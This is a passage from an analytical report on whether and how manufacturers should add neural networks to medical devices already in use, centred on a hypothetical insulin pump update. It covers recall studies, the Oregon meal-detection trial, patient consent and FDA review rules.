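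The FDA has fewer people to pursue such questions than it used to. Former and current staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its key units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting.

### Medtronic's heart monitors

A LINQ monitor sits under the skin and records the heart's rhythm. It flags abnormal rhythms and pauses for a doctor to review, but gives no treatment. Somebody has to read every false alert, so Medtronic added a neural network called AccuRhythm AI to reduce their number.

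The FDA's AI list has an entry dated 5 April 2023 that covers two generations of the monitor, Reveal LINQ and LINQ II, and also names the "AccuRhythm AI ECG Classification System". This wording suggests but doesn't confirm that the AI is separate software that rechecks recordings after the monitor has sent them. If so, people who already had a monitor could benefit without any change to its firmware, and the implant would run no neural network. LINQ monitors also change often, with at least three entries on the list between August 2022 and April 2023.

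According to Reuters, Medtronic says on its website that AccuRhythm has greatly reduced false alerts while retaining true ones. The company also acknowledges that the network can misclassify real abnormal rhythms and pauses. Reuters gives no error rates, but even a low error rate could hide many true alerts. If the monitors produced a hypothetical 100,000 true alerts a year and the network kept 99% of them, doctors would not see the other 1,000.

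The FDA has received at least 16 reports in which the monitors allegedly failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentions an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one abnormal event, and that some of the others were caused by data display problems, not by the AI. It declined to explain each incident fully. Even if Medtronic is right, a display that hides an event from the doctor is still a system failure, though retraining the network wouldn't fix it.

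Sixteen is a small number for widely used monitors, but missed events are especially unlikely to be reported, because a doctor learns of a missed pause only if something else reveals it, such as another recording or the patient fainting. If the network discards recordings that the monitor has already sent, Medtronic could learn more by having cardiologists read a random sample of the discarded recordings to estimate how many real events the network loses.

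The new-function update for the insulin pump would have a similar problem. A stroke during sinus surgery is so unusual that people look for a cause, but low glucose is common in people who take insulin. If the pump doses at night for a meal the wearer never ate, the wearer may therefore treat the low glucose, go back to sleep and report nothing. But the pump records every glucose reading and dose, so the manufacturer could search for automatic meal doses followed by low glucose without waiting for complaints.

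### What recalls add

Recalls are better documented than adverse-event reports because the manufacturer has acknowledged a fault and the FDA has classified it. A recall can be a correction that doesn't require anyone to return the device, and for software the correction is often another update, as with TruDi's version 2.3.2. Three teams have studied recalls of devices on the FDA's AI list.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls across 60 devices (6.3%). The study counted a recall once for each device it affected, so a single fault in four listed devices could count four times. 79 of the recalls (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

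That percentage somewhat overstates how early recalls happen, because the FDA cleared many of these devices recently, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't have had a recall in its fourth year. The team's survival estimates account for this, and recalls still peak early. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, a further 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that.

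An early recall may be a sign of limited testing. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found a weaker link. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with no public information about such a study had an estimated 1.39 times the recall hazard of those with a study, but the 95% credible interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference.

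Ren and colleagues found higher recall rates for implants and for devices with hardware, but these rates don't measure the effect of adding AI. All 903 devices in the study contain AI, so it has no similar devices without AI to compare them with.

The study does, however, offer a rough check on how well adverse-event reports work as a warning system. The team searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The team may have missed some matches because product names differed, but a manufacturer shouldn't treat a lack of reports as proof that an update is working. The reports and notices they did find can't always count as advance warning, because a European safety notice and a US recall may be two announcements of the same fault.

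Only one of the three studies looks closely at causes. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by recorded cause. Software design accounted for 68 (42%), compared with 32% of recalls of software-related devices in general and 7% of recalls of all 510(k) devices. Software changes were the recorded cause of seven recalls (4.3%), of which four involved design changes and three involved failures to control a change properly. The share for software-related devices in general was slightly lower, at 2.9%, but the difference means little with only seven cases.

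| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI devices covered | 950 | 903 | 878, all cleared through 510(k) |
| Recalls found | 182, across 60 devices | 43 devices with a recall | 162 |
| Recalls put down to later changes | 2, by subtraction | not reported | 7 to software changes, 11 to changes of any kind |

Lee and colleagues also had a category for changes made after a device went on sale. Their four other categories add up to 180 of the 182 recalls, which leaves two for this one. Taken at face value, both studies suggest that updates rarely cause recalls.

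These counts are probably too low. In Chen and colleagues' data, manufacturers were still investigating 37 recalls. If all of them involved a software change, the share would rise from 4% to 27%. The categories also overlap. When an update introduces a badly designed function, a manufacturer can reasonably record the cause as software design, and the totals don't show whether the design error was present at launch or added by a later update. Manufacturers do most of this analysis themselves, and the FDA checks their reasoning.

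Some faulty updates are missing from the data. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the FDA's database does not label as recalls. If a manufacturer noticed a network performing badly and replaced its weights in the next routine update, without declaring a recall, none of the three studies would count the problem. Chen and colleagues also excluded devices that had gone through premarket approval, the stricter US route for the highest-risk devices.

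None of the studies can show how often an update that adds AI makes a device worse, because that requires knowing how many such updates there have been, and the FDA's list doesn't separate them from new products. A recall soon after clearance doesn't show which kind failed, because the clearance may have been for an update or a new product. A proper study would record when each version reached users, how many people used it, and which faults appeared under it. Manufacturers of connected devices could collect most of this automatically. For example, the maker of the insulin pump could have each of its 100,000 pumps send its software version with every batch of glucose readings, starting several months before the update to provide a baseline.

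## What would justify the change, and must the patient agree?

Nobody knows how often adding AI makes a device worse, so a manufacturer planning such an update has to estimate the risk. The standard procedure for this mainly suits new devices that patients have yet to accept, whereas an update changes a device that patients already rely on. This difference affects what the manufacturer should compare the update with, and whether the patient's original agreement still covers the device.

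### The benefit-risk test

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates both for each, reduces the risks, and judges whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The standard ranks safer design first among the ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms and limits, and then warnings and training.

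For the new-function update, the main hazard is a dose for a meal the wearer did not eat. The harm ranges from mild low blood sugar to death. The probability of harm depends on how often the network detects a meal that isn't there and how often the resulting dose causes a harmful low. Engineers could improve the network to reduce false detections, and limit the dose so that fewer of them cause harm. A warning in the manual would do little to protect a wearer who is asleep.

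The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) describes how US reviewers weigh benefits and risks for the highest-risk devices and for some new types of device. They consider how large a benefit is, how long it lasts and how many patients get it. A large benefit to a few people can outweigh risks that a small benefit could outweigh only if it reached many. Reviewers also consider how severe and frequent the harms are and how long they last.

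The guidance generally excludes theoretical risks from this weighing, because a "probable risk" needs scientific evidence. A rare neural network fault that no trial was large enough to reveal might therefore count as uncertainty, a separate factor, rather than as a probable risk. The FDA may tolerate more uncertainty when a novel device meets an unmet medical need, particularly if patients have few alternatives. People whose pumps already work have an alternative, so a manufacturer should not expect much extra tolerance.

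The guidance also relies on patients being able to choose. It calls a risk unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would accept it in exchange for the benefit. A device can therefore pass even if many patients would refuse it, on the assumption that they can choose something else. An update that installs automatically on 100,000 pumps removes that choice. The FDA adds that people who have adapted well to a chronic disease may tolerate less risk and want more benefit in return. Many pump wearers are in this group.

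### What the update has to beat

An update that adds a neural network to an insulin pump has to be better than the pump as it works now. Comparing it with no insulin would justify even a mediocre network, because almost any working pump is better than no insulin. The update should also be better than the best one the manufacturer could make without AI. If an update adds a network and also corrects a badly chosen glucose target, any improvement in glucose control could come entirely from the new target.

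The replacement update does poorly in both comparisons. A perfect copy of the old controller would not improve the wearer's health, and an imperfect copy or a failed installation could harm it. A pump already in use has enough memory and speed to run the old controller, so the wearer benefits only if the reduced computation allows something else, such as longer battery life or a new function that needs the memory.

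A manufacturer could reply that it should install the network first and the new function later, because engineers can trace a fault more easily when only one thing has changed. That is a good reason for the order, but wearers would bear the risk of the first change for a function that might never arrive. The manufacturer could put the network only in new pumps, whose buyers may get a cheaper or smaller device in return. Existing pumps could keep the old controller until the new function is ready, and the manufacturer could then justify the two changes together.

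The new-function update offers a benefit wearers would notice, but it also has more alternatives. The pump could instead sound an alert when glucose rises and nobody has announced a meal, or it could have a single "I'm eating" button that requires no carbohydrate estimate. Rodrigues and colleagues report that in the six-person AIDANET pilot, time in range was 70.5% with a simplified announcement of this kind and 67.7% with no announcements.

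Rule-based dosing software can also work without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a January 2026 article, describes a trial of AAPS, an open-source dosing program, in 16 adolescents at a residential camp. They spent three days entering carbohydrates, three days announcing meals without amounts, and three days announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three periods, and glucose did not fall below 54 mg/dL in the period without announcements. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and results may differ outside a camp. Still, it means that a manufacturer can't credit a neural network with the whole benefit of ending meal announcements, only with what it adds to a good set of rules.

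### The Oregon trial of meal detection

In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (2023), Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University tested a network much like the one in the new-function update. They added it to a pump system that uses model predictive control.

The network receives 32 quantities calculated from the last two hours of glucose and insulin data, including the average glucose, its rate of change and the time of day. It estimates the probability that the person has eaten and assigns the meal to one of five sizes, from under 20 grams of carbohydrate to 80 or more. The system reports a meal when the probability exceeds 0.86. The team trained the network on 199 simulated patients over 14 days, with a third of the meals given without insulin. They weighted the training so that overestimating a meal counted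 as a worse error than underestimating it.

The system then recommends a dose:

dose = (1 − minutes since the meal ÷ 100) × estimated carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The dose is smaller the later the meal is detected, because late insulin is more likely to cause low blood sugar after the meal's effect has passed. For a meal with 30 grams of carbohydrate detected after 25 minutes, in someone whose ratio is 10, the dose is 0.75 × 30 ÷ 10, or 2.25 units.

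Fifteen adults enrolled, and each was to attend two daytime sessions in random order. The controller ran alone in one session and with the network in the other. Each person ate the same breakfast of their choice in both sessions, with 45 to 66 grams of carbohydrate, and took no insulin for it beforehand. Thirteen people completed the trial. The other two withdrew because of high glucose or high ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. The trial had two primary outcomes, the results the team had chosen in advance to judge success.

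| In the four hours after breakfast | Effect of adding the network | 95% confidence interval | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total rise in glucose above its starting level (primary) | −23.6 mg·h/dL | −120.6 to 73.4 | 0.63 |
| Time in range (primary) | +9.1 points | −1.5 to 22.9 | 0.09 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | −10.8 points | −24.4 to −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | slightly higher | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.52 |
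| Time below 54 mg/dL | slightly higher | −0.4 to 1.3 | 0.46 |

Neither primary outcome improved significantly. Time above 180 mg/dL fell significantly, by about 26 minutes out of four hours, but one borderline result among five is weak evidence by itself. If the network had no effect and the five results were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 23%. The results are related, so the true chance is different.

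The network may still work. Four hours after breakfast, median glucose was 148.5 mg/dL with the network and 191.0 mg/dL without it. The trial had thirteen people, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. Two people withdrew during the session without the network, and leaving them out of the analysis may also have hidden some of the benefit. These results are a reason to run a larger trial, but not to update 100,000 pumps.

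The comparison also favours the network because the controller got no warning of the meal in either session. The trial therefore shows what the network might do for someone who forgets to announce a meal. People who announce meals reliably get their insulin before eating, which works better than a dose 25 minutes afterwards. If they stopped announcing meals because the pump could dose without it, their glucose control might get worse. But announcements are often wrong. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues cite a study in which people overestimated 49% of meals under 30 grams and underestimated 64% of those of 60 grams or more.

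The system also did not dose on its own. A phone alert showed the estimated meal, the participant had to acknowledge it and could correct the amount, and an investigator reviewed the dose before the pump delivered it. Investigators changed 54.5% of the doses for real meals, by 0.35 units on average, and reduced only one, by 1.5 units. The team concludes that the system was cautious, which seems right for those meals. But the study tested something closer to the alert that is the alternative to the new-function update than to the update itself.

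### How many false meals, and how much insulin

Participants ate 24 meals during the sessions with the network, including lunches the team added to test detection. The network detected 20 of them (83.3%), after 25.9 minutes on average. It also detected four meals that nobody had eaten, so 16.6% of its 24 detections were false. One false detection followed a sharp rise in glucose at about 8:30 in the morning, and another came after a participant took sugar to treat low glucose.

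At these rates, someone who eats three meals a day would have 3 × 0.833 = 2.5 true detections a day. There is one false detection for every five true ones, so they would also have 0.5 false detections a day, or 50,000 a day across 100,000 wearers. The estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the false share runs from 4.7% to 37.4%. At the same sensitivity, that range corresponds to between one false detection every eight days and three every two days.

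False detections may depend more on hours of use than on the number of meals. If each of the 13 sessions with the network lasted about ten hours, there were four false detections in 130 hours, or roughly three every four days. Neither calculation covers nights, which the trial did not include. Sharp rises should be less common during sleep, but a sensor can read falsely low when someone lies on it, and its recovery can look like a sharp rise.

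Whether this rate is tolerable depends on the size of the mistaken dose. In an adult whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, a mistaken dose of 2.25 units would lower it by about 110. That might be harmless if glucose were at 200 mg/dL and rising, but at 120 it would be dangerous unless the wearer ate about 22 grams of carbohydrate or the pump withheld background insulin. A pump that normally delivers one unit an hour would have to pause for two and a quarter hours to withhold as much insulin as the mistaken dose contained. Glucose could still dip, because the mistaken dose acts before the pause has its full effect.

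If the network's largest meal size were estimated at only 80 grams, the dose after 25 minutes would be 6 units. This could lower glucose by 300 mg/dL, and the pump would need to withhold six hours of background insulin to compensate. A sensible limit would therefore be the amount the pump can withhold over the next hour or so, about one unit for this wearer. The limit would also reduce the benefit after real meals, and only a trial can show by how much.

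In the trial, the team calculated a risk score for low glucose after each of the four false detections. The score was zero after three and stayed below the threshold for increased risk after the fourth. This is mildly reassuring, but people were checking the doses. The team plans to stop the network from reacting to sugar taken to treat low glucose, provided the wearer reports it. A function meant to free people from reporting meals would then rely on a report from someone who may be confused because their glucose is low.

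The rate of harm per false meal would have to be extremely low. At 50,000 false meals a day, or about 18 million a year, one emergency per million false meals would mean 18 emergencies a year. To keep the number at 5, the figure in the earlier invented example, no more than about one false meal in 3.6 million could cause an emergency. No trial of a few dozen people can show a rate that low, so the manufacturer would have to limit the dose tightly enough that a false meal rarely causes harm.

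### Is it fair to change a device people rely on?

Updates have their greatest advantage in implants, because the alternative is an operation. A hypothetical example in the FDA's guidance gives the surgery for one implant a 1% chance of death. At that rate, 100 of every 10,000 people who needed a replacement would die, so even a fairly risky update could be better than surgery. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* makes this argument about the St. Jude pacemakers, whose owners got a security fix without an operation. But the argument applies only when the device has a fault that needs correcting. If the pacemaker works well, the alternative to an update is to leave it alone, which carries no surgical risk.

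The best argument for changing the pump is that it would reduce the patient's daily work. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, every person interviewed described a lighter burden after using a system that needs no meal announcements. Some described being "on holiday from diabetes". But questionnaires in the same study showed no significant change in diabetes distress or in confidence about avoiding lows. A real change could have gone undetected with only about 15 respondents, or the questionnaires may not have measured what people valued. The interviews may also exaggerate the system's appeal, because the participants had volunteered to try it.

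Adolescents may gain more. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* covers young people with high average glucose, many of whom struggle to announce meals to the device. Over eight weeks, they spent 45% of the time in the target glucose range with a fully closed loop, compared with 32% with a standard pump and sensor. This supports offering the new-function update first to people who often miss meal doses, because they have the most to gain.

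The main objection is that wearers accepted a particular pump, with the risks it had then, and the update gives them a different one. A manufacturer can answer that the old pump also harms people, and that withholding a better one lets those harms continue. But that doesn't answer the objection for a wearer who never misses a meal dose and stands to gain little. The solution is to leave meal detection off until the wearer turns it on. This is easy when the update adds a function, but much harder for the update that replaces the controller, because the pump would have to keep both controllers.

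Critics also suspect that companies add AI because it sells, as one of the TruDi lawsuits alleges. A commercial motive doesn't make an update unsafe, and companies have such motives for good updates too. But it is a reason to require a comparison with the best update without AI, because a manufacturer that wants to advertise a neural network has little interest in finding out that a simpler change, such as adding a button, would be enough.

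### Consent and the "accept" button

Informed consent normally covers the treatment, its benefits, its risks and the alternatives. A doctor can answer questions, and the patient can refuse and still get other care. A tap on "accept" shows only that someone touched the screen, and the wearer may have seen just a line about improved performance, with no option except to be reminded the next day. The Oregon participants gave written consent before they used the network and could correct its doses, but someone who got the same network in a routine update might have neither protection.

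The usual consent rules fit software updates badly because they rely on a clinician being present, and an update can go straight from the manufacturer to an insulin pump. In the United States, consent to treatment depends mostly on state law and on what clinicians tell patients, while the FDA's consent rules cover research. In the United Kingdom, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling requires doctors to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Some companies do involve clinicians in updates. When Tandem offered its Control-IQ dosing software to existing US pump users in 2020, they needed a prescription and had to complete training first.

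In 2017 ICS-CERT, a US government cybersecurity team, recommended that healthcare providers discuss Abbott's pacemaker firmware update with patients and weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of the update. It left the final decision to the physician's judgement. For a 2018 update to Abbott's implanted defibrillators, the FDA recommended installation at the next regular visit, or at another time depending on the preferences of patient and physician, according to the American Hospital Association (2018).

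When clinics discussed the pacemaker update with patients, most did not have it installed. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* describes a study of 10,854 patients in which a quarter chose the update, and a Canadian study of 155 in which six (3.9%) did. Clinics' advice probably explains part of the low uptake. *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* notes that a patch's failure rate may be well known while the chance of an attack is not, so some clinicians may advise patients against the patch. If only a quarter of 100,000 pump wearers accepted an update, 75,000 would still be using the old version.

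*Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* also notes that the risk of a connected device can change over its lifetime. Consent at the start can't cover everything that later software may do, so it may seem obvious to ask again. *Beyond Clinical Risk* (Thompson, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when new risks emerge. It asked 2,666 US adults to imagine needing a pacemaker and to choose between an internet-connected model with better care and an unconnected one with better security. About 66% preferred the connected model. The share was 74.5% among those who read that hackers might steal data and 59.9% among those who read that an attack might threaten their physical safety.

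All participants then imagined that they had the connected model and that someone had found a security flaw in it. Among those who had preferred that model, 61.4% said they were unlikely to switch off the connection, while 82.1% of those who had preferred the other model said they were likely to. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the first choice acts as an anchor. But people with stable preferences would answer the same way, and the team did not assign the first choice at random, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The choices were also hypothetical, and the risk was hacking, not AI. The effect of physical danger is still relevant, since a network that doses insulin poses such a danger.

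In studies of patients' views on AI, many want a say in its use. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 participants (66.7%) considered it important to be involved in deciding whether their care uses AI. Some of the others were happy to leave the decision to their doctors but still wanted to know whether AI was used. Professionals are more divided. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates wanted patients to be notified, while physicians worried that notification would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. One participant compared notifying patients to asking their permission to use a type of suture.

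The comparison with sutures is reasonable for the replacement update if the network gives the same doses. A surgeon can choose the thread because the patient has agreed to the operation and the choice hardly affects the result. Clear notice, with a way to object, might be enough. The comparison doesn't work for the new-function update, where the pump starts giving large doses that the wearer used to decide on. That is closer to a new treatment, so the manufacturer should get the wearer's explicit agreement before switching the function on.

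A member of the public interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* suggested that patients should have a choice while people are still testing an AI system, but not after it has been shown to work. This is a useful rule for the replacement update, whose early users face the most uncertainty. For meal dosing, though, even good long-term evidence wouldn't show whether a particular wearer wants the trade-off.

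### What happens to people who refuse

Patients have little choice if refusing one part of an update means losing another. Abbott's 2018 defibrillator update combined a security fix with a warning for batteries that drain too early. Both were useful, so few patients would have wanted only one. But RAPS reported that installation carried its own risk, because the defibrillator might be unable to pace or shock the heart while in back-up mode. If a pump manufacturer combined a security fix with automatic meal dosing, a wearer who refused the update because they distrusted the automatic dosing would be left with a known security hole.

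Manufacturers have a practical reason to combine changes. Each optional part doubles the number of versions in use, so three options produce eight combinations, all of which engineers ought to test. The best compromise is probably to send everyone the same update with the new function switched off. The network would take up memory but not affect doses, and patients could get the security fix without accepting the new function. Engineers would still need to check that the switch works.

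Wearers who refuse the update can also slowly lose support. No company can maintain every old version forever, and a pump without security fixes gradually becomes less safe. A manufacturer could state in advance how long it will support the version without the network, so that wearers who refuse have time to find another pump. Users of some older Medtronic insulin pumps lost support more abruptly in 2019. Medtronic could not adequately update the pumps against security risks, and about 4,000 US patients had to move to other models, according to MIT's *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*. Those patients could take off the old pump, but someone with an implant might need surgery to remove it.

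### When the manufacturer closes

A patient's agreement may be worth little if the company fails, as the Argus II retinal implant shows. Second Sight made the implant, which gave limited artificial vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. More than 350 people received one. Fierce Biotech reports that Second Sight began to phase out the implant in 2019, nearly collapsed financially, and in February 2022 planned to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants. Repairs and upgrades were no longer available.

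One patient phoned the company and learned that it had just laid off its staff and would not deliver the promised upgrades, according to an IEEE Spectrum investigation reprinted by StatNano (2022). A single broken wire could now permanently end a user's artificial vision. An implant that no longer works can also interfere with MRI scans, and removing it may be painful or expensive. Ross Doerr, another user, told Science Friday that "lifetime support" had meant support only for as long as the company lasted.

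Argus II users, who lost upgrades they wanted, and the pump wearers, who may get one they don't want, both depend on a manufacturer that controls the software and may go out of business. The University of Cape Town's *Who Cleans Up After Failed Implants?* (2025) raises practical questions, such as who supplies security patches after a company closes and who pays to remove an implant when its software fails. Patients can't settle these questions by reading a consent form more carefully, but a manufacturer could at least tell them before implantation what would happen, and set aside money for repairs or removal.

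*Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*, a 2026 essay, proposes a legal remedy for AI-controlled implants in the nervous system, under which manufacturers would deposit their source code, model weights and signing keys with a public trust. If a company went bankrupt or ended support, the code would enter the public domain so that others could maintain it. The essay also proposes that basic functions run on the device itself, so that they keep working if a server shuts down.

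Running the network on the device would keep an insulin pump working after its manufacturer closed, but nobody would correct the network if a new glucose sensor made its doses less accurate. Escrow, as such a deposit is called, could help only if it included more than the essay lists. A programmer can repair ordinary code by reading it, but retraining the network would also require the training data, or the simulator that produced them, and the tests that the original passed. The trust should pass the signing keys to a single successor that takes legal responsibility for what it signs, because publishing them would let anyone sign a harmful update.

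## When does United States law require a new review of the update?

A manufacturer that considers an update worth its risk must also decide whether the FDA has to review it before the 100,000 pumps receive it. That depends on how the device reached the market and how the change could affect patients. The same rules apply to adding a neural network as to any other change.

### Changes to a cleared device

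The Omnipod 5's dosing software reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an earlier device called the predicate. If the pump's software was cleared the same way, it needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in intended use, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Intended use means the medical purpose and the patients for which the device is authorised.

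If neither applies, the manufacturer can release the update after documenting the change under its quality system, the set of procedures it must follow in designing and making devices. The FDA may not see the manufacturer's reasoning until an inspection. For instance, if Acclarent decided that TruDi's 2021 AI package needed no new application, the explanation would be in the company's files.

The word "could" makes the test strict, because the manufacturer has to consider what the change might do if something went wrong. Good test results therefore don't by themselves remove the need for a 510(k). Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a patch that only strengthens security usually needs only documentation, as does a fix that only returns the device to its cleared specification. A new 510(k) is likely if the change creates a new risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against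 such harm, or could significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

The replacement update doesn't change the intended use, but it could affect safety. The network never copies the original doses exactly, and the results of UVA's pilot don't establish how large its errors can be. Because a wrong insulin dose can kill, the manufacturer would find it hard to defend documenting the change and filing nothing on the grounds that the network gives the same doses.

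The new-function update more clearly needs a new 510(k), because a dose for a meal the wearer did not eat is a new way for the pump to cause serious harm. This is true whether or not unannounced meals count as a new intended use. The update would still need a new 510(k) if the network were sent switched off but the wearer could turn it on.

### Devices with premarket approval

The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval (PMA), such as pacemakers. Their manufacturers must file a supplement for any change "affecting the safety or effectiveness" of the device, unless an exception applies. The effect need not be significant, so more changes require review. Manufacturers must still tell the FDA in periodic reports about changes that don't require a supplement.

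Supplements differ in how much the FDA examines. In a real-time supplement, the agency and the manufacturer jointly review a minor change in a meeting or similar forum. A 180-day supplement gets a fuller review, and a panel-track supplement is for major changes that need substantial clinical data. A network that decides when a pacemaker should pace the heart would hardly count as minor, even if it imitated the old software closely.

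### The rules for insulin dosing software

US law treats the software that calculates insulin doses as a separate device from the pump. On 13 December 2019 the FDA placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Interoperable automated glycemic controller*, defines it as a device that automatically calculates drug doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them. The definition doesn't depend on how the software calculates doses, so it can cover a neural network as well as model predictive control. It also doesn't mention meal announcements.

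Devices in this class must meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. MobiHealthNews reported at the time that these cover the connection with other devices, cybersecurity and clinical relevance. The regulation also allows the FDA to require data collection after sale to monitor for rare adverse events. When the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the first software in the class, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed delivery could still lead to dangerously low or high glucose.

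In practice, applicants compare their software with an earlier dosing algorithm, called the predicate, and add a clinical study. In one case that Innolitics summarises, the predicate was Control-IQ and the study mainly aimed to show that the new algorithm was non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a preset margin. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm on 3 December 2025, 176 days after receiving the application on 10 June.

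The obvious predicate for the replacement update is the pump's present algorithm. The two have the same intended use but different technology, and the FDA accepts different technology only if it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer could argue that both raise the same question, whether the doses are safe. A sceptical reviewer could reply that only the network may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The manufacturer will probably win the argument if it has good evidence about such situations.

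A predicate is harder to find for the new-function update. The Omnipod 5, for example, is a hybrid system, so a comparison with it would provide little evidence of how often the network doses for meals that nobody ate. If the FDA decided that these doses raised a different question of safety, the manufacturer would have to use another route, probably De Novo classification, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate.

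### Approval in advance for later changes

A manufacturer that retrained its network every year and waited 176 days for each clearance would be waiting almost half the time. Congress created an exception on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) explains that a change needs no PMA supplement or new 510(k) if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the agency has already authorised.

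Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may approve a plan for a device with premarket approval only "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it later. For cleared devices, the planned changes must leave the device substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The reissued version has the same three-part plan and limits and a matching set of six examples, judging by the summary in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, and using a plan is optional.

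To see how a plan works, suppose the FDA has cleared the pump's meal-detecting network and the manufacturer wants to retrain it each year.

The first part of the plan is the description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the performance it should achieve. For example, the manufacturer might commit to raising the share of meals detected from 83% to at least 90% without increasing the number of false detections per day. The FDA advises including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also say whether all pumps will get the same weights and whether software will make any of the changes automatically. A plan can therefore cover an adaptive model, but the FDA suggests setting boundaries on what such a model may change.

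The second part is the modification protocol. For each change, it sets out how the manufacturer will collect and manage data, retrain the network, test the result and release the update. Engineers must keep the test data separate from the training data, and the test data should generally come from other sites. They should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, because comparing it only with the most recent one would allow small losses to add up over several updates. Since the network controls a pump, they should also test the effect on the hardware.

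In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together. For instance, if the plan also allowed a new glucose sensor, the manufacturer would have to consider whether a network retrained on the old sensor's data would still work with the new one.

### What a plan can and can't cover

Every change under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to stay within the device's indications for use, which describe in more detail the condition and patients the device is for. The FDA would find most changes to the indications hard to assess in advance. One possible exception is a change that adds a compatible device to the indications.

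The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, of which the table shows four.

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting a patient's deterioration before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
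| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for a group of patients with too little earlier data | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube software | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

The ventilator example is the most relevant to the pump. The manufacturer makes exactly the change it planned, but still needs a new application because it can't use the planned reference standard (the source it treats as the correct answer). Similarly, if the pump's manufacturer had planned to establish mealtimes from photographs and then had to rely on food diaries, it would probably have to apply to the FDA again, even if the retrained network did well.

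The software does not treat the patient by itself in any of the six examples. The ventilator software recommends settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The guidance therefore does not cover how much a manufacturer may change under a plan when a network sets doses and nobody checks them. Its only relevant advice is the general recommendation to talk to the FDA early about high-risk, life-sustaining and implantable devices.

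An answer at an FDA webinar in January 2025 suggests that a plan can cover only limited changes. Someone asked whether clinical studies done under a plan would need an investigational device exemption, the permission UVA obtained before its first trial. According to the transcript, *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA's Aneesh Deoras replied that this depends on the device, but that a change needing an exemption would probably be too significant for a plan. A plan may therefore suit a retrained meal detector that engineers can check on recorded data, but may not suit one that they must first let dose people in a trial.

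### If the new version fails its test

The protocol should state that if a change fails its test, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. But *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) highlights that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks the release. If the manufacturer traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it may test again.

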